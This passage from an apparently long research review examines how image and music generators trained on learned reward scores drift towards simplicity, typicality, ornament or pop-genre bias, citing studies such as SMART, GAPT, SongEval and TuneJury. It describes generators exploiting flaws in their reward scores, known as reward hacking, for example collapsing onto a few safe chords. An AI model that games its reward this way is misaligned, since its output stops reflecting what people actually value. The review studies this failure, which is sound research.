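To correct this, they added rewards based on checklists that a language model writes for each prompt. A faithfulness reward checks that the requested content is present. A constraint reward checks that the picture contains nothing unwanted, and applies only when the user seems to want the prompt followed strictly. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator to the untrained one.

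| Rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The preference score and the faithfulness reward worked well together, but neither was much use alone. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and scenery. Applying the constraint reward to every prompt removed harmless background details too, in one case leaving a flat white field. As with Janus-Pro, rewards based on content produced plain pictures, while the preference score encouraged ornament.

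With all three rewards, the win rate as judged by Gemini rose from 53.7% when the preference model had learned from 10,000 votes to 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. But the preference-only result shows that even millions of votes did not make the score safe to maximise by itself. The random colour changes may have prevented one exploit but not others, although the Arena model also differs from HPS in its votes and underlying network.

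Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the version trained with all three rewards and found two common faults. Some pictures contained garbled text that nobody had requested. Others looked like photographs when the prompt had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers added detectors that cancel any positive preference reward for a picture with either fault, but they add no reward when the faults are absent. Giving a bonus for avoiding the faults worked much worse, with a win rate of 52.6% against 63.5%, perhaps because the bonus became another score for the generator to exploit.

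Adding the detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but averaging the weights of the versions trained with and without them raised it to 66.0%. In blind votes on the public leaderboard, the averaged version gained 69 Elo points over untrained FLUX.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that Arena's voters like the images the method produces. It can't show whether the score is free of those voters' biases, because the score was trained on the same kind of votes.

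### Simple, typical or neither

Images became simpler most clearly when the reward came from object detection, prompt matching or checklists. With preference scores, the main sign of simplicity is smooth surfaces, which Shen and colleagues attribute to PickScore and Chen and colleagues to HPSv2.1. Consistent with this, Xu found that blurring photographs of faces raised their PickScore. But a picture with smooth surfaces can still have a vivid background and added ornament, so it can lose fine detail without becoming simpler in composition.

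Typicality is harder to establish, because pictures can resemble one another without being typical. A generator that made only purple pictures of one unusual face would have no variety, but its pictures would not be typical. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the faces resembled one another, but did not compare them with an average face. The drift from storybook illustration to photorealism is better evidence for typicality, since a common style replaced a rare one. The glossy, overexposed look is at most typical of a certain kind of generated picture, because ordinary photographs and paintings don't share it.

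The purple and reddish tints, extreme saturation, duplicated limbs and garbled text are neither simple nor typical. Most of them look like errors in the scores or things the scores don't measure. Voters may really like embellishment, by contrast, even though it makes pictures more complex. They may also like it only in moderation, as with colour, or mistake it for effort when they compare two pictures quickly.

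A direct test of typicality would be to generate many pictures of each subject before training and average their vectors, using a network that was not part of the reward. If the pictures generated after training were closer to that average than most of the earlier ones, the score would have pushed the generator towards typical pictures. If they clustered tightly but far from the average, the score would favour a particular look unusual for the generator.

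## Music generators trained on learned rewards

Music unfolds in time, so listeners can try to predict each note or chord, and researchers can measure how expected it was. This makes it easier to tell simplicity from typicality than in pictures. One piano note repeated for a minute is simple, while a four-part hymn is much more complex but typical enough that someone who grew up singing hymns can often guess the next chord.

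### Pleasure in predictable and surprising music

The usual measure of surprise is information content, the negative base-2 logarithm of a note's probability given the notes before it. A note with a probability of 1/2 has an information content of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has 5 bits. Uncertainty, or entropy, is the average information content of the possible next notes, weighted by their probabilities. It is high when many continuations are about equally likely. The two measures can differ at a given moment, because a listener can be nearly certain what is coming and still be surprised.

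Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, calculated the information content and uncertainty of melodies with IDyOM, a program that had learned its probabilities from 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies. They played 55 melodies from real music, each about 30 seconds long, to 43 people, who rated how much they liked each one. The analysis left out melodies that a listener recognised. For both measures, liking followed the inverted U that Berlyne had proposed.

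The curve peaks on the predictable side, at an information content about 1.2 standard deviations below that of the average melody. With information content measured in standard deviations, the fitted formula has a linear coefficient of −0.21 and a squared coefficient of −0.09. The curve bends only slightly. It explained 26.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 25.3% for a straight line, and both figures include differences in how generously people rate. Twelve of the 43 listeners showed no inverted U.

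In a second study, 27 people heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. Repetition should make a melody easier to process, but people liked the melodies less as they were repeated. The inverted U remained but peaked near the middle of the range this time, so the position of the peak may depend on the choice of melodies and listeners.

Earlier evidence for an inverted U was mixed. Gold and colleagues cite a review in which only 15 of 57 studies found one. *Surprise, Liking and Error Perception in Musical Listening* adds that 35 studies found that liking only rose or only fell, which would happen if the music covered just half of the range. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, report new support from humans and budgerigars.

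*Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019) applied the same measures to chords from American pop songs. It reports that listeners felt high pleasure when they were confident about the next chord but it surprised them, and also when they were uncertain but heard an expected chord. *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, suggests that listeners in the second case may have enjoyed guessing correctly.

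Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these ratings in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* and reported the effect sizes. The 39 listeners had used a slider to rate 1,009 chords from 30 songs, without the melody or lyrics. The table shows the pleasantness, in standard deviations, that the coefficients imply for chords one standard deviation above or below average in surprise and uncertainty.

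| | Expected chord | Surprising chord |
|---|---|---|
| Listener confident | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Listener uncertain | 0.30 | −0.58 |

Expected chords were pleasant whether or not the listener had been confident. Surprising chords were about average when the listener had been confident and unpleasant otherwise, and they become more pleasant than average only at more extreme values. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* found the opposite interaction in two large samples, where participants preferred larger surprises in uncertain melodies and smaller ones in predictable melodies. That paper also found an inverted U, so the inverted U is better supported than any claim about which situations make surprises pleasant.

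Cheung and colleagues also used a simulation of the ear and short-term memory, with no information about musical style, to estimate how different each chord sounded from the ones just before it. Pleasantness rose with this difference (0.19) and fell with surprise as IDyOM measures it (−0.31). Listeners liked a change of sound, but preferred one that their experience of pop music had led them to expect. Repeating a chord is the simplest way to continue, so this result favours typicality over simplicity.

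### What Audiobox Aesthetics measures

In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an aesthetic predictor for recordings. They thought a single quality rating would mix up too many things, so their raters scored each clip from 1 to 10 on four scales.

| Scale | What raters considered |
|---|---|
| Production quality | Clarity, dynamics, balance of frequencies and other technical matters |
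| Production complexity | Number of components, from a lone piano to a symphony orchestra |
| Content enjoyment | Emotional impact, artistic skill, originality and personal taste |
| Content usefulness | How likely they would be to use the clip in a video of their own |

The training data were about 97,000 clips of speech, sound effects and music, mostly 10 to 30 seconds long, with three ratings each. The predictor processes ten seconds at a time and averages the results for longer recordings. A piece that loops the same ten seconds for three minutes therefore gets the same score as the ten seconds alone. The score can't reflect whether a theme returns or develops. Raters for SongEval, a later collection, heard whole songs and could take this into account.

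Because complexity has its own scale, we can check whether predicted enjoyment simply follows it. For 1,000 clips of real music, predicted enjoyment was unrelated to the complexity that people heard (correlation −0.004) and fairly strongly related to production quality (0.64). But in a set of 500 clips, 400 of them from music generators, predicted enjoyment had a correlation of 0.46 with complexity, similar to that of people's own ratings of overall quality (0.49). This may be because weak generators often produce thin or broken music, so having several parts is a sign that a clip turned out well. The score therefore does not reward complexity in general, but it may for the kind of music that a generator produces during training.

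The predictor's scores also correlated less strongly with people's enjoyment on that set (0.66) than on real music (0.75), perhaps because its training data contained no generated audio.

Meta hired 158 raters through a vendor, accepting only people who agreed well with experts about production quality and complexity. Tjandra and colleagues say the raters represent the general public's opinions, whereas *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) says they had audio-related backgrounds. Neither source gives their countries, musical training or favourite kinds of music. People who work with audio might well enjoy a clean recording more than other listeners do.

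### A piano model trained to be enjoyable

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano generator with the content enjoyment score as the reward. The generator writes MIDI, a format that records which keys to press, when and how hard, but contains no sound. It had already learned from about 217,000 MIDI files. At each training step, it wrote eight pieces for each of eight prompts, which gave only a random time signature and tempo. Software played the pieces on a sampled Yamaha piano, and the predictor scored the first ten seconds of each. Training used the same group method as many image generators, with a KL penalty, and its 200 steps took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

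They also scored ten-second excerpts from 11 real piano recordings, as well as silence and white noise. The table gives some of the results.

| Excerpt | Predicted enjoyment | Predicted complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chopin, Waltz Op. 69 No. 2 | 7.60 | 3.50 |
| Einaudi, *Nuvole Bianche* | 7.41 | 3.47 |
| Mozart, Sonata K. 545 | 6.95 | 3.03 |
| Nancarrow, Study for Player Piano No. 21 | 6.40 | 3.95 |
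| Cage, Sonata for Prepared Piano No. 1 | 5.96 | 2.62 |
| Silence | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| White noise | 2.37 | 1.99 |

Silence, the simplest and most predictable recording possible, and white noise, the least predictable, both scored far below all the real recordings, which ranged from 5.96 to 7.60. A score that rewarded simplicity alone would rank silence highest. Among the real recordings, the low scores for Cage, who put screws and other objects between the piano's strings, and Nancarrow, who wrote for a mechanical piano, fit a preference for typical piano music. But with only one excerpt from each composer, the differences could also come from the recordings.

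The sound of the piano affects the score. When Jonason and colleagues played the same ten MIDI pieces on five sampled pianos, average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60, a gap about three quarters as large as the one between Cage and Chopin. They used one piano throughout training, so the generator could raise its score only by changing the notes and how hard they were struck.

After training, the generator wrote pieces with more notes, more of them sounding at once, and fewer empty beats. The pieces covered a wider range of pitch, with more notes in the low octaves. More of them strayed from a single major or minor scale, which suggests more chromaticism. The playing was softer on average but varied more in loudness, whereas some pieces from before training had no variation in loudness. Training on prompts from real pieces, instead of random tempos and time signatures, produced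 similar changes.

None of this resembles a drift towards simplicity, but a few of the changes may have affected the score partly by altering the sound. A sampled piano usually has a mellower tone when played softly, and the experiment with five pianos shows that tone alone can change the score.

Listeners also preferred the trained generator. Fourteen researchers from a university computer science department each rated up to 30 excerpts, half from the generator before training and half from after. The average rating rose from 4.08 to 5.30 on a ten-point scale, a gain of 1.22 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.83. The gain varied between listeners with a standard deviation of 0.87, so if it follows a bell curve, about one listener in twelve would prefer the untrained generator.

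This is encouraging, but the 14 listeners were a convenience sample of colleagues. They heard clips of the same length as those the predictor scores, so the test could not show whether they would get bored in the second minute. Some of the improvement may also have been easy, because the untrained generator sometimes produced almost nothing. Jonason and colleagues removed its completely silent outputs from the comparison, which if anything favours the untrained generator.

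The scores exaggerate the quality of the music. Many of the trained generator's pieces scored higher than the recordings of Chopin and Oscar Peterson, but listeners gave them an average of only 5.30. Jonason and colleagues reasonably attribute the high scores to a weakness in the predictor. This is not yet reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because listeners preferred the trained generator to the one it started from.

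### Rich pieces that resemble one another

Jonason and colleagues then trained the generator for 1,000 steps, once with the KL penalty and once without, and the scores rose further. They took 1,000 pieces from each version and averaged their piano rolls, which are charts of the notes sounding at each moment. If the pieces all differ, the average is a blur. The averages became more sharply patterned during training, and were sharpest without the penalty, which suggests that many of the pieces must have been playing the same notes at the same times.

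The researchers do not report a measure of diversity for these versions or test them on listeners. An average piano roll also can't show whether individual pieces stayed as rich as they were after 200 steps. The longer runs are therefore good evidence that the pieces are similar to one another, but they provide little evidence about how complex the pieces are.

A reward for richer pieces can still make a generator's output less varied, because it scores each piece separately. As with images, hard training on such a score favours copies of the top-scoring piece, however rich that piece is.

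Compression makes the difference easy to see. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone compresses 1,000 pieces from a generator, first separately and then as a single file, where the software can also exploit repetition between pieces.

| Generator | Total size, compressed one at a time | Size as a single file |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, varied pieces | 2,000 KB | 1,600 KB |
| Rich, similar pieces | 5,000 KB | 300 KB |

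Each piece from the second generator contains two and a half times as much information as a piece from the first, but the second generator's whole collection contains less than a fifth as much as the first's. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for the piano model's outputs. It would take little effort, and it would also show whether the individual pieces stayed rich in the longer runs.

The generator's output shows signs of narrowing after only 200 training steps. Before training, its pieces varied widely in how many notes they had, but afterward most had around 70. We would expect this from a reward that peaks at a certain fullness, as human liking seems to. Under such a reward, thin pieces gain notes and crowded ones lose them, and the average rises while the differences shrink.

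A listener would eventually notice that the pieces are nearly identical, and might come to like them less. In the second study by Gold and colleagues, people liked melodies less as they heard them again. The predictor's score for a piece doesn't depend on how many similar pieces came before it.

### Chords for a live melody

A different kind of reward pushed music towards plain repetition. Wu, Brade and colleagues trained a generator to add chords to a melody as someone plays it (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025). The generator must choose each chord before it receives the note that the chord will accompany.

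The main reward measures coherence, or how well the chords fit the melody. It comes from networks trained on existing songs, without human ratings. Some match melodies with chord sequences as CLIP matches pictures with captions. Others estimate the probability that a melody and its chords come from the same song. Generators trained on this reward tended to repeat a few safe chords.

One reason is probably that the generator has to guess which chord will fit the melody. Suppose the next bar will suit C major with a probability of 50%, F major with 30% and G major with 20%. A generator that always plays C will be right half the time, while one that picks among the three chords at random in those proportions will be right only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Varying the chords therefore lowers the score unless the generator can predict which one will fit.

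Wu and colleagues had already tried to prevent repetition by training with a KL penalty, a bonus for varied choices and a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but the collapse still happened. A generator can avoid the last penalty by alternating between two chords, and one musician complained that an earlier system, ReaLchords, "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

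Their solution, GAPT, adds an adversarial reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's chord sequences from those in real songs. The extra reward is −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real. As the generator improves, the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output.

The table shows results for melodies from songs set aside for testing, and for songs from a collection not used in training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is again the Vendi score, which here is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

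| Chords from | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before reward training | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

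Training on coherence improved harmony but reduced diversity by about 30% on the test songs and by half on the new collection. Adding the adversarial reward restored diversity to about the level of real songs and also improved harmony slightly. The adversarial reward increased diversity with another training method too, from 16.9 to 26.6 on the test songs.

The chords also became simpler. Chords in the original test songs contain 3.28 different notes on average, compared with 3.18 in music generated with the adversarial reward and 3.00 without it. An average of 3.00 suggests that nearly every chord was a plain triad. Wu and colleagues report these figures to show that no system inflated its scores by using crowded chords that contain almost any melody note. The figures are also the most direct evidence that the coherence reward favours simplicity.

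Twelve experienced musicians played with GAPT, ReaLchords and the generator before reward training, without knowing which was which. They rated GAPT significantly higher than ReaLchords for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Diversity in these sessions was 11.8 for GAPT and 9.8 for ReaLchords, while harmony was almost the same (0.467 and 0.462). So the musicians valued something that the harmony measure did not capture. The difference between the two systems may not be due to the adversarial reward alone, because ReaLchords had also learned from fewer songs and had no bonus for varied choices, and the musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacks only the adversarial reward.

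### Why the adversarial reward restores variety

The adversarial reward favours chords that could have come from a real song, so in a sense it rewards typicality. But it also discourages the generator from playing the most common progression every time, because real songs vary, and a collection that repeated one progression would be unlike any real collection.

The formula makes this precise. For the best possible discriminator, the reward for a chord progression works out as

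reward = log(1 + share of real songs / share of the generator's output).

If a progression makes up 5% of real songs and the generator plays it half the time, the reward is log(1.1), or about 0.10. If the generator plays it only 1% of the time, the reward is log(6), or about 1.79. The reward for a pattern therefore falls as the generator uses it more. A fixed score such as content enjoyment can't adjust in this way, because it ignores what else the generator produces.

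Real discriminators are less exact, and Wu and colleagues limited theirs by updating it only 67 times in 1,000 training steps so that the generator could keep up. Giving the adversarial reward twice the weight lowered harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456 and left diversity about the same.

An adversarial reward might keep the piano model's outputs varied in the same way, but it would also pull the music back towards the original MIDI files, including whatever listeners disliked about them.

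### Coherence and enjoyment

The two main rewards, coherence and content enjoyment, measure different things. Coherence measures only whether chords fit a melody. An unusual chord or an extra note in a chord can reduce the fit. If it fits no better than a triad, the generator gets no extra reward for making the music more interesting. Content enjoyment is based on ratings from people who were told to consider emotion, skill and originality, and who presumably gave low ratings to clips where little happened. A piano piece can therefore score higher by becoming fuller, at least up to a point.

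Image generators showed the same division between plain scenes and ornament. In both music and images, rewards for correctness seem to produce simplicity, while rewards learned from human liking favor ornament.

The two music experiments in this comparison differ in much besides the reward. The piano model writes whole pieces, whereas the chord generator has to follow an unpredictable partner, which by itself encourages safe choices. When Wu and colleagues replaced the fixed melodies with a melody generator that had learned to adapt to chords, the chord generator with no reward training did as well as GAPT on harmony (0.650 and 0.648) and better on diversity (18.1 and 12.9). A fairer test would train the chord generator on content enjoyment, scored from the melody and chords played together on a sampled piano, and compare it with the version trained on coherence. If the new version also settled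 on two or three triads, the cause would be the task rather than the reward.

It is still unknown whether content enjoyment tracks typicality. The trained piano model wrote fuller music, but fuller music can be more predictable from note to note, as a steady accompaniment pattern is. Chromaticism also increased, which suggests less predictable music, but the increase shows up only as a longer tail in the distribution. A program like IDyOM, trained on real piano music, could measure the information content of the notes before and after training. If it fell, the score had made the music both fuller and more predictable. If it rose and then settled at a moderate level, the predictor would have learned something like the inverted U that Gold and colleagues found in people.

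## Automatic song ratings and musical genre

Most listeners know some genres far better than others. A score that follows typicality should therefore favour songs that resemble the most familiar genre. Researchers have looked for this bias most closely in SongEval, the name of both a collection of song ratings and the predictor trained on them.

### Five ratings of whole songs

*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 2,399 complete songs, about 140 hours of music. ChatGPT wrote lyrics and style descriptions for nine genres, in English and Mandarin, and five generators turned them into songs. The collection also contains a few real songs and some deliberately included failures. Sixteen people with formal musical training rated the songs, four per song, on five scales from 1 to 5.

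| Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Smooth transitions and a consistent emotional tone |
| Memorability | A melody, rhythm or lyric that stays in the mind after one listen |
| Naturalness | Breathing and phrasing that suit the words and the rhythm |
| Clarity | Recognisable sections, such as verse and chorus, in a logical order |
| Musicality | Overall enjoyment of the melody, harmony, instruments and voice |

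Coherence, memorability and clarity nearly describe a song that is easy to take in. A predictor trained on these ratings might therefore reward ease simply because raters were asked to score those qualities. But under the instructions, raters could also score a novel structure as high as a conventional one if it was clear and made musical sense.

The best predictor that Yao and colleagues trained had correlations of about 0.91 with the ratings of songs outside its training data. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did worse in a later competition, with a correlation of 0.63. That figure combines results for single songs with results for generators' averages, and it gives most weight to a test set with songs from six unfamiliar generators. The competing predictors also tended to underrate the best songs.

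### One number under five names

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, found that every pair of SongEval's five dimensions had a correlation above 0.95. If all ten pairs were at exactly 0.95, a single overall score would capture 96% of the variance in the five, leaving only 4% for all the differences between, say, a catchy song and a well-structured one. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the raters' scores or the predictor's, but a predictor trained on five nearly identical sets of ratings will give a song nearly the same score on all five dimensions.

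SongEval's five scores might overlap because raters who like a song rate it higher on everything. Another possible reason is that weak generators produce songs that are badly sung, incoherent and forgettable all at once. The competition's organisers included songs with one quality degraded, such as memorable but incoherent ones. Checking whether the five scores diverge on those songs would be a good test of how much they overlap.

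In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a scorer consider the dimensions separately by having it critique each one before giving the five scores. Its average squared error on unheard SongEval songs was 0.232, compared with 0.288 for a predictor of the usual kind. They then trained a song generator to raise the average of the five scores. The SongEval predictor's ratings of the new songs rose by 0.05 or 0.06 on every dimension. This could happen because the five scores are nearly the same or because the songs improved on every dimension. The predictor and the reward learned from the same ratings, so the gains are weak evidence that listeners would prefer the new songs. The largest gain on the Audiobox scales was in complexity, which is consistent with the piano generator writing fuller pieces after training on one of those scales.

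### Genre in the training data

To find out whether SongEval uses genre as a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues first looked at its training data.

| Genre | Songs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1,131 | 3.50 |
| Country | 106 | 3.43 |
| World | 16 | 3.23 |
| Rock | 253 | 3.17 |
| Electronic | 106 | 3.03 |
| Hip-hop | 287 | 2.90 |
| Blues | 70 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 262 | 2.73 |
| Others | 101 | 2.65 |
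| Jazz | 67 | 2.44 |

Nearly half the songs are pop, and pop has the highest average rating. Yao and colleagues list only 459 pop songs, perhaps because they counted songs by the genre requested, while Zhang and colleagues labelled them by how they sound. If so, the generators often produced pop when prompted for another genre.

The generators may simply be better at pop than at jazz, so these averages do not prove that the raters were biased. Differences between the genre averages also account for only about 9% of the variance in ratings, which the errors and correlations reported by Yao and colleagues imply is about 1.2. The predictor explained more than 80% of the variance on songs outside its training data, so it must respond to much besides genre, possibly including which of the five generators made a song.

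### Scores for real recordings

Zhang and colleagues next ran SongEval on real recordings. They used 50 from each of ten genres in MTG-Jamendo, a collection of openly licensed music, and 100 from each of ten genres in another collection, M6. On MTG-Jamendo, pop averaged around 3.5 and jazz below 2.5, almost the same as in the training data. The gaps on M6 were similar, and classical music also scored low.

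The weaknesses of song generators can't explain low scores for real jazz. Zhang and colleagues regard the recordings as roughly matched in production quality, but had no human ratings to confirm that the jazz was as good as the pop. The absence of singing is another possible cause. SongEval was trained on songs, and one of its dimensions concerns the singer's breathing, so it may give low scores to instrumental music of any genre. Comparing instrumental and sung jazz would test this.

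### Choices within and across genres

The third step compares SongEval with people's choices, using data from *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026). For that dataset, 31 annotators chose the more musical piece in each of 4,027 pairs of generated pieces. A second, much larger set contains choices made by Qwen3-Omni, an AI model that can process audio.

On the five most common genres, SongEval matched 68.7% of the human choices and 54.9% of Qwen3-Omni's. The 54.9% figure is weak evidence against SongEval, because Qwen3-Omni matched the human choices only 60.4% of the time. It chose jazz over pop in 75% of comparisons, while people chose jazz in 54%.

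When both pieces belonged to the same genre, SongEval's ratings matched people's judgments 66.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 74.6% for hip-hop and 72.0% for rock, but only 64% to 66% for pop, jazz and classical music. So although SongEval gives pop higher scores, it doesn't judge pop more accurately than other genres.

Its accuracy was higher, at 71.3%, when comparing songs from different genres. Relying on genre can help here because people's choices also differed by genre. The table shows how often the first genre won according to people, SongEval and a corrected version of SongEval.

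| Comparison | People | SongEval | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop against rock | 64.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Pop against hip-hop | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Pop against jazz | 46.2% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Pop against classical | 67.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Rock against hip-hop | 89.3% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Rock against classical | 66.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Hip-hop against classical | 56.0% | 42.9% | 44.0% |
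| Jazz against classical | 60.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% |

SongEval overrated pop by 13 to 15 percentage points against rock, jazz and classical music, but not against hip-hop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it also undervalues classical music, but in this table it does so only against pop. Against rock, hip-hop and jazz, it overrated classical music by 13 to 19 points.

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few comparisons. The pop and jazz figures, for example, would match 13 comparisons in which people preferred the pop song six times and SongEval scored it higher eight times. Zhang and colleagues also report 87.9% accuracy for pop against jazz. That figure can't come from the same comparisons, because a 15-point gap in win rates means at least 15% of the predictions were wrong.

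### Likeness to pop

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on SongEval's internal features to tell pop from other music, and used its confidence that a recording was pop to measure how closely the recording resembled pop. The rank correlation between this measure and SongEval's score was 0.88 on M6 and 0.81 on MTG-Jamendo.

The method may inflate these correlations. SongEval's features come from a network trained to predict ratings, so they presumably carry a lot of information about the score. Since pop scores higher on average, a classifier that identifies pop from these features may rely on whatever raises the score. Measuring similarity to pop with a separate network would avoid this. It would also help to test the correlation within a single genre. If jazz recordings that sound more like pop score higher than other jazz, SongEval's preference for pop reflects more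 than a difference in average scores between genres.

### The proposed correction

To weaken the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues retrained the predictor with two changes. The first cubes each song's squared error, so that a song with twice the squared error counts eight times as much. The second keeps a running average of the error in each genre and adds a penalty when a genre's average differs from the overall average.

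Agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 71.5% overall, from 66.9% to 70.3% within genres, and from 71.3% to 73.5% across genres. The correlation with likeness to pop fell by about 0.2, to 0.68 on M6 and 0.62 on MTG-Jamendo. Either change alone improved agreement less.

The correction had a mixed effect on the bias towards pop. Pop's win rate against jazz now matches people's exactly, but its win rates against rock and classical music moved further from theirs. This is less surprising because the second change equalises errors across genres, not scores, so a predictor that perfectly reproduced the raters' low scores for jazz would incur no penalty. If the ratings undervalue jazz, only better ratings can fix that, and Zhang and colleagues agree that more balanced data remain essential.

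### What accuracy on human choices establishes

Several newer scorers predict human choices about as well as SongEval. *CMI-RewardBench* tested some of them on 500 of its own pairs and on 1,340 votes from Music Arena, a website where users hear two generated pieces and pick one. SongEval correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices in the first set and 73.9% in the second. The benchmark's own reward model, CMI-RM, which also receives the prompt, predicted 78.2% and 73.4%. On 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena, MuseCritic predicted 71.4% of the choices, four more than SongEval.

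These figures are high considering how often people disagree. When other annotators judged the 500 pairs, they agreed with the original choice 75.2% of the time. If every annotator picks the generally preferred piece with the same probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so *q* is about 0.855. Even a perfect predictor of the general preference would score only about 85%.

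But high accuracy across genres doesn't show that a scorer detects merit, because a scorer could achieve it by recognising genre alone. When people compared pop with hip-hop, always choosing pop would match their choices 83.2% of the time, compared with SongEval's 79.5%. When they compared rock with hip-hop, always choosing rock would match 89.3% of the time, compared with SongEval's 69.5%. Within a genre, recognising genre alone would do no better than chance, so SongEval's 66.9% is better evidence that it detects something else.

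Accuracy also depends on which generators made the music. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 17,500 human comparisons, some derived from SongEval's ratings. It agreed with 72% of the 1,340 Music Arena votes, but with only 54% of votes from February and March 2026, when newer generators had joined the site. CMI-RM's accuracy fell to 56%. Adding one fixed correction per generator, fitted to about 100 new votes, restored around five percentage points of TuneJury's accuracy. A generator's characteristic sound therefore seems to shift the score of everything it makes, much as genre does.

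### Musicality and the prompt

*CMI-RewardBench* also analyzes votes on Music Arena, where users give a single overall verdict. It uses a logistic regression to predict those verdicts from CMI-RM's scores for musicality and for match with the prompt. The weights were 1.23 for musicality and 0.20 for the match, so a one-point advantage in musicality multiplies the odds of winning by 3.4, while a one-point advantage in the match multiplies them by 1.2.

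The paper concludes that musicality dominates, but the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.85, which makes their effects hard to separate. The match score alone predicted 69.7% of votes, not far below the 73.4% for musicality alone, and combining them gave no improvement. The regression also uses predicted scores, so if CMI-RM measures musicality more accurately than it measures the match, the regression will give musicality some of the weight that should go to the match.

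The prompt can affect judgements of musicality too. A version of CMI-RM trained with the prompts judged musicality correctly on 75.6% of pairs, compared with 70.2% for a version trained without them. The paper suggests that a listener who knows the prompt asked for a "lo-fi" piece may hear its rough sound as a choice rather than a flaw. SongEval receives no prompt, so it can't adjust its ratings for the genre requested.

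CMI-RM also tends to score some genres higher than others, with classical music, jazz and pop rated more musical than electronic or experimental music. Since jazz scores well with CMI-RM, its low scores from SongEval probably come from the training data and not from any quality that makes jazz hard for every listener or network to process.

### Optimising TuneJury's score

Kim and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of two music generators to raise TuneJury's score. They compared the resulting music with 706 real recordings, using a distance that is low when the two collections contain similar kinds of sound in similar proportions.

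| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux before | −0.98 | 4.26 | 0.150 |
| TangoFlux after | 0.58 | 2.05 | 0.193 |
| SAO-small before | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.196 |
| SAO-small after | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.189 |

TangoFlux, which started with low scores, moved closer to the real recordings, while SAO-small started closer and moved away. If the score measured only closeness to this reference music, both should have moved closer. More likely, making weak music more like ordinary music can raise its score, but raising the score of better music requires some other change, which may exploit errors in the score. The result for SAO-small comes from only 30 prompts, and its score rose on 19 of them. But when Kim and colleagues trained a third generator on its own highest-scoring pieces, its score also rose while its distance from the real recordings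 grew, from 1.76 to as much as 2.43. They ran no new listening tests, so we don't know whether people preferred the results.

TuneJury doesn't consistently score real music above generated music. In a comparison of real recordings with music from four generators, listeners gave the real music the highest average rating for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third.

### Pop as typicality, and recording quality

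Songs close to pop are typical at the level of genre, since pop is the most common genre in SongEval's training data and probably the most familiar to many listeners. But commonness alone doesn't explain the ratings. Among the other nine categories, the number of songs has almost no relation to the average rating (a rank correlation of 0.10). Country is rare but scores nearly as high as pop, perhaps because country songs also tend to have a singer, verses and a catchy chorus. Songs seem to score well when they resemble a kind of work that raters liked, just as pictures that resemble admired photographs score well with the LAION predictor.

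Simplicity could contribute to pop's higher ratings, since jazz and classical music often have more complicated harmony. But the predictor also rated hip-hop, which often repeats a short loop, well below pop. Zhang and colleagues did not measure complexity, so the two explanations are hard to separate here.

SongEval's accuracy within genres suggests that it tracks something besides genre, but that could be recording quality. On the 500 *CMI-RewardBench* pairs, Audiobox's production quality score predicted which piece people found more musical 73.8% of the time, slightly more often than SongEval did. The annotators' guidelines listed clean production as part of musicality, which helps explain this. On Music Arena, SongEval was more accurate than the production score (73.9% vs. 67.5%), so it probably tracks something besides recording quality there, unless it just measures recording quality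 better.

Kim and colleagues' editing tests show that TuneJury responds to both sound quality and musical order. Adding noise as loud as the music lowered the average score of eight recordings from −0.10 to −2.62. Playing the recordings backwards instead lowered it to −0.74. Noise can't explain that second drop, but music played backwards is extremely atypical.

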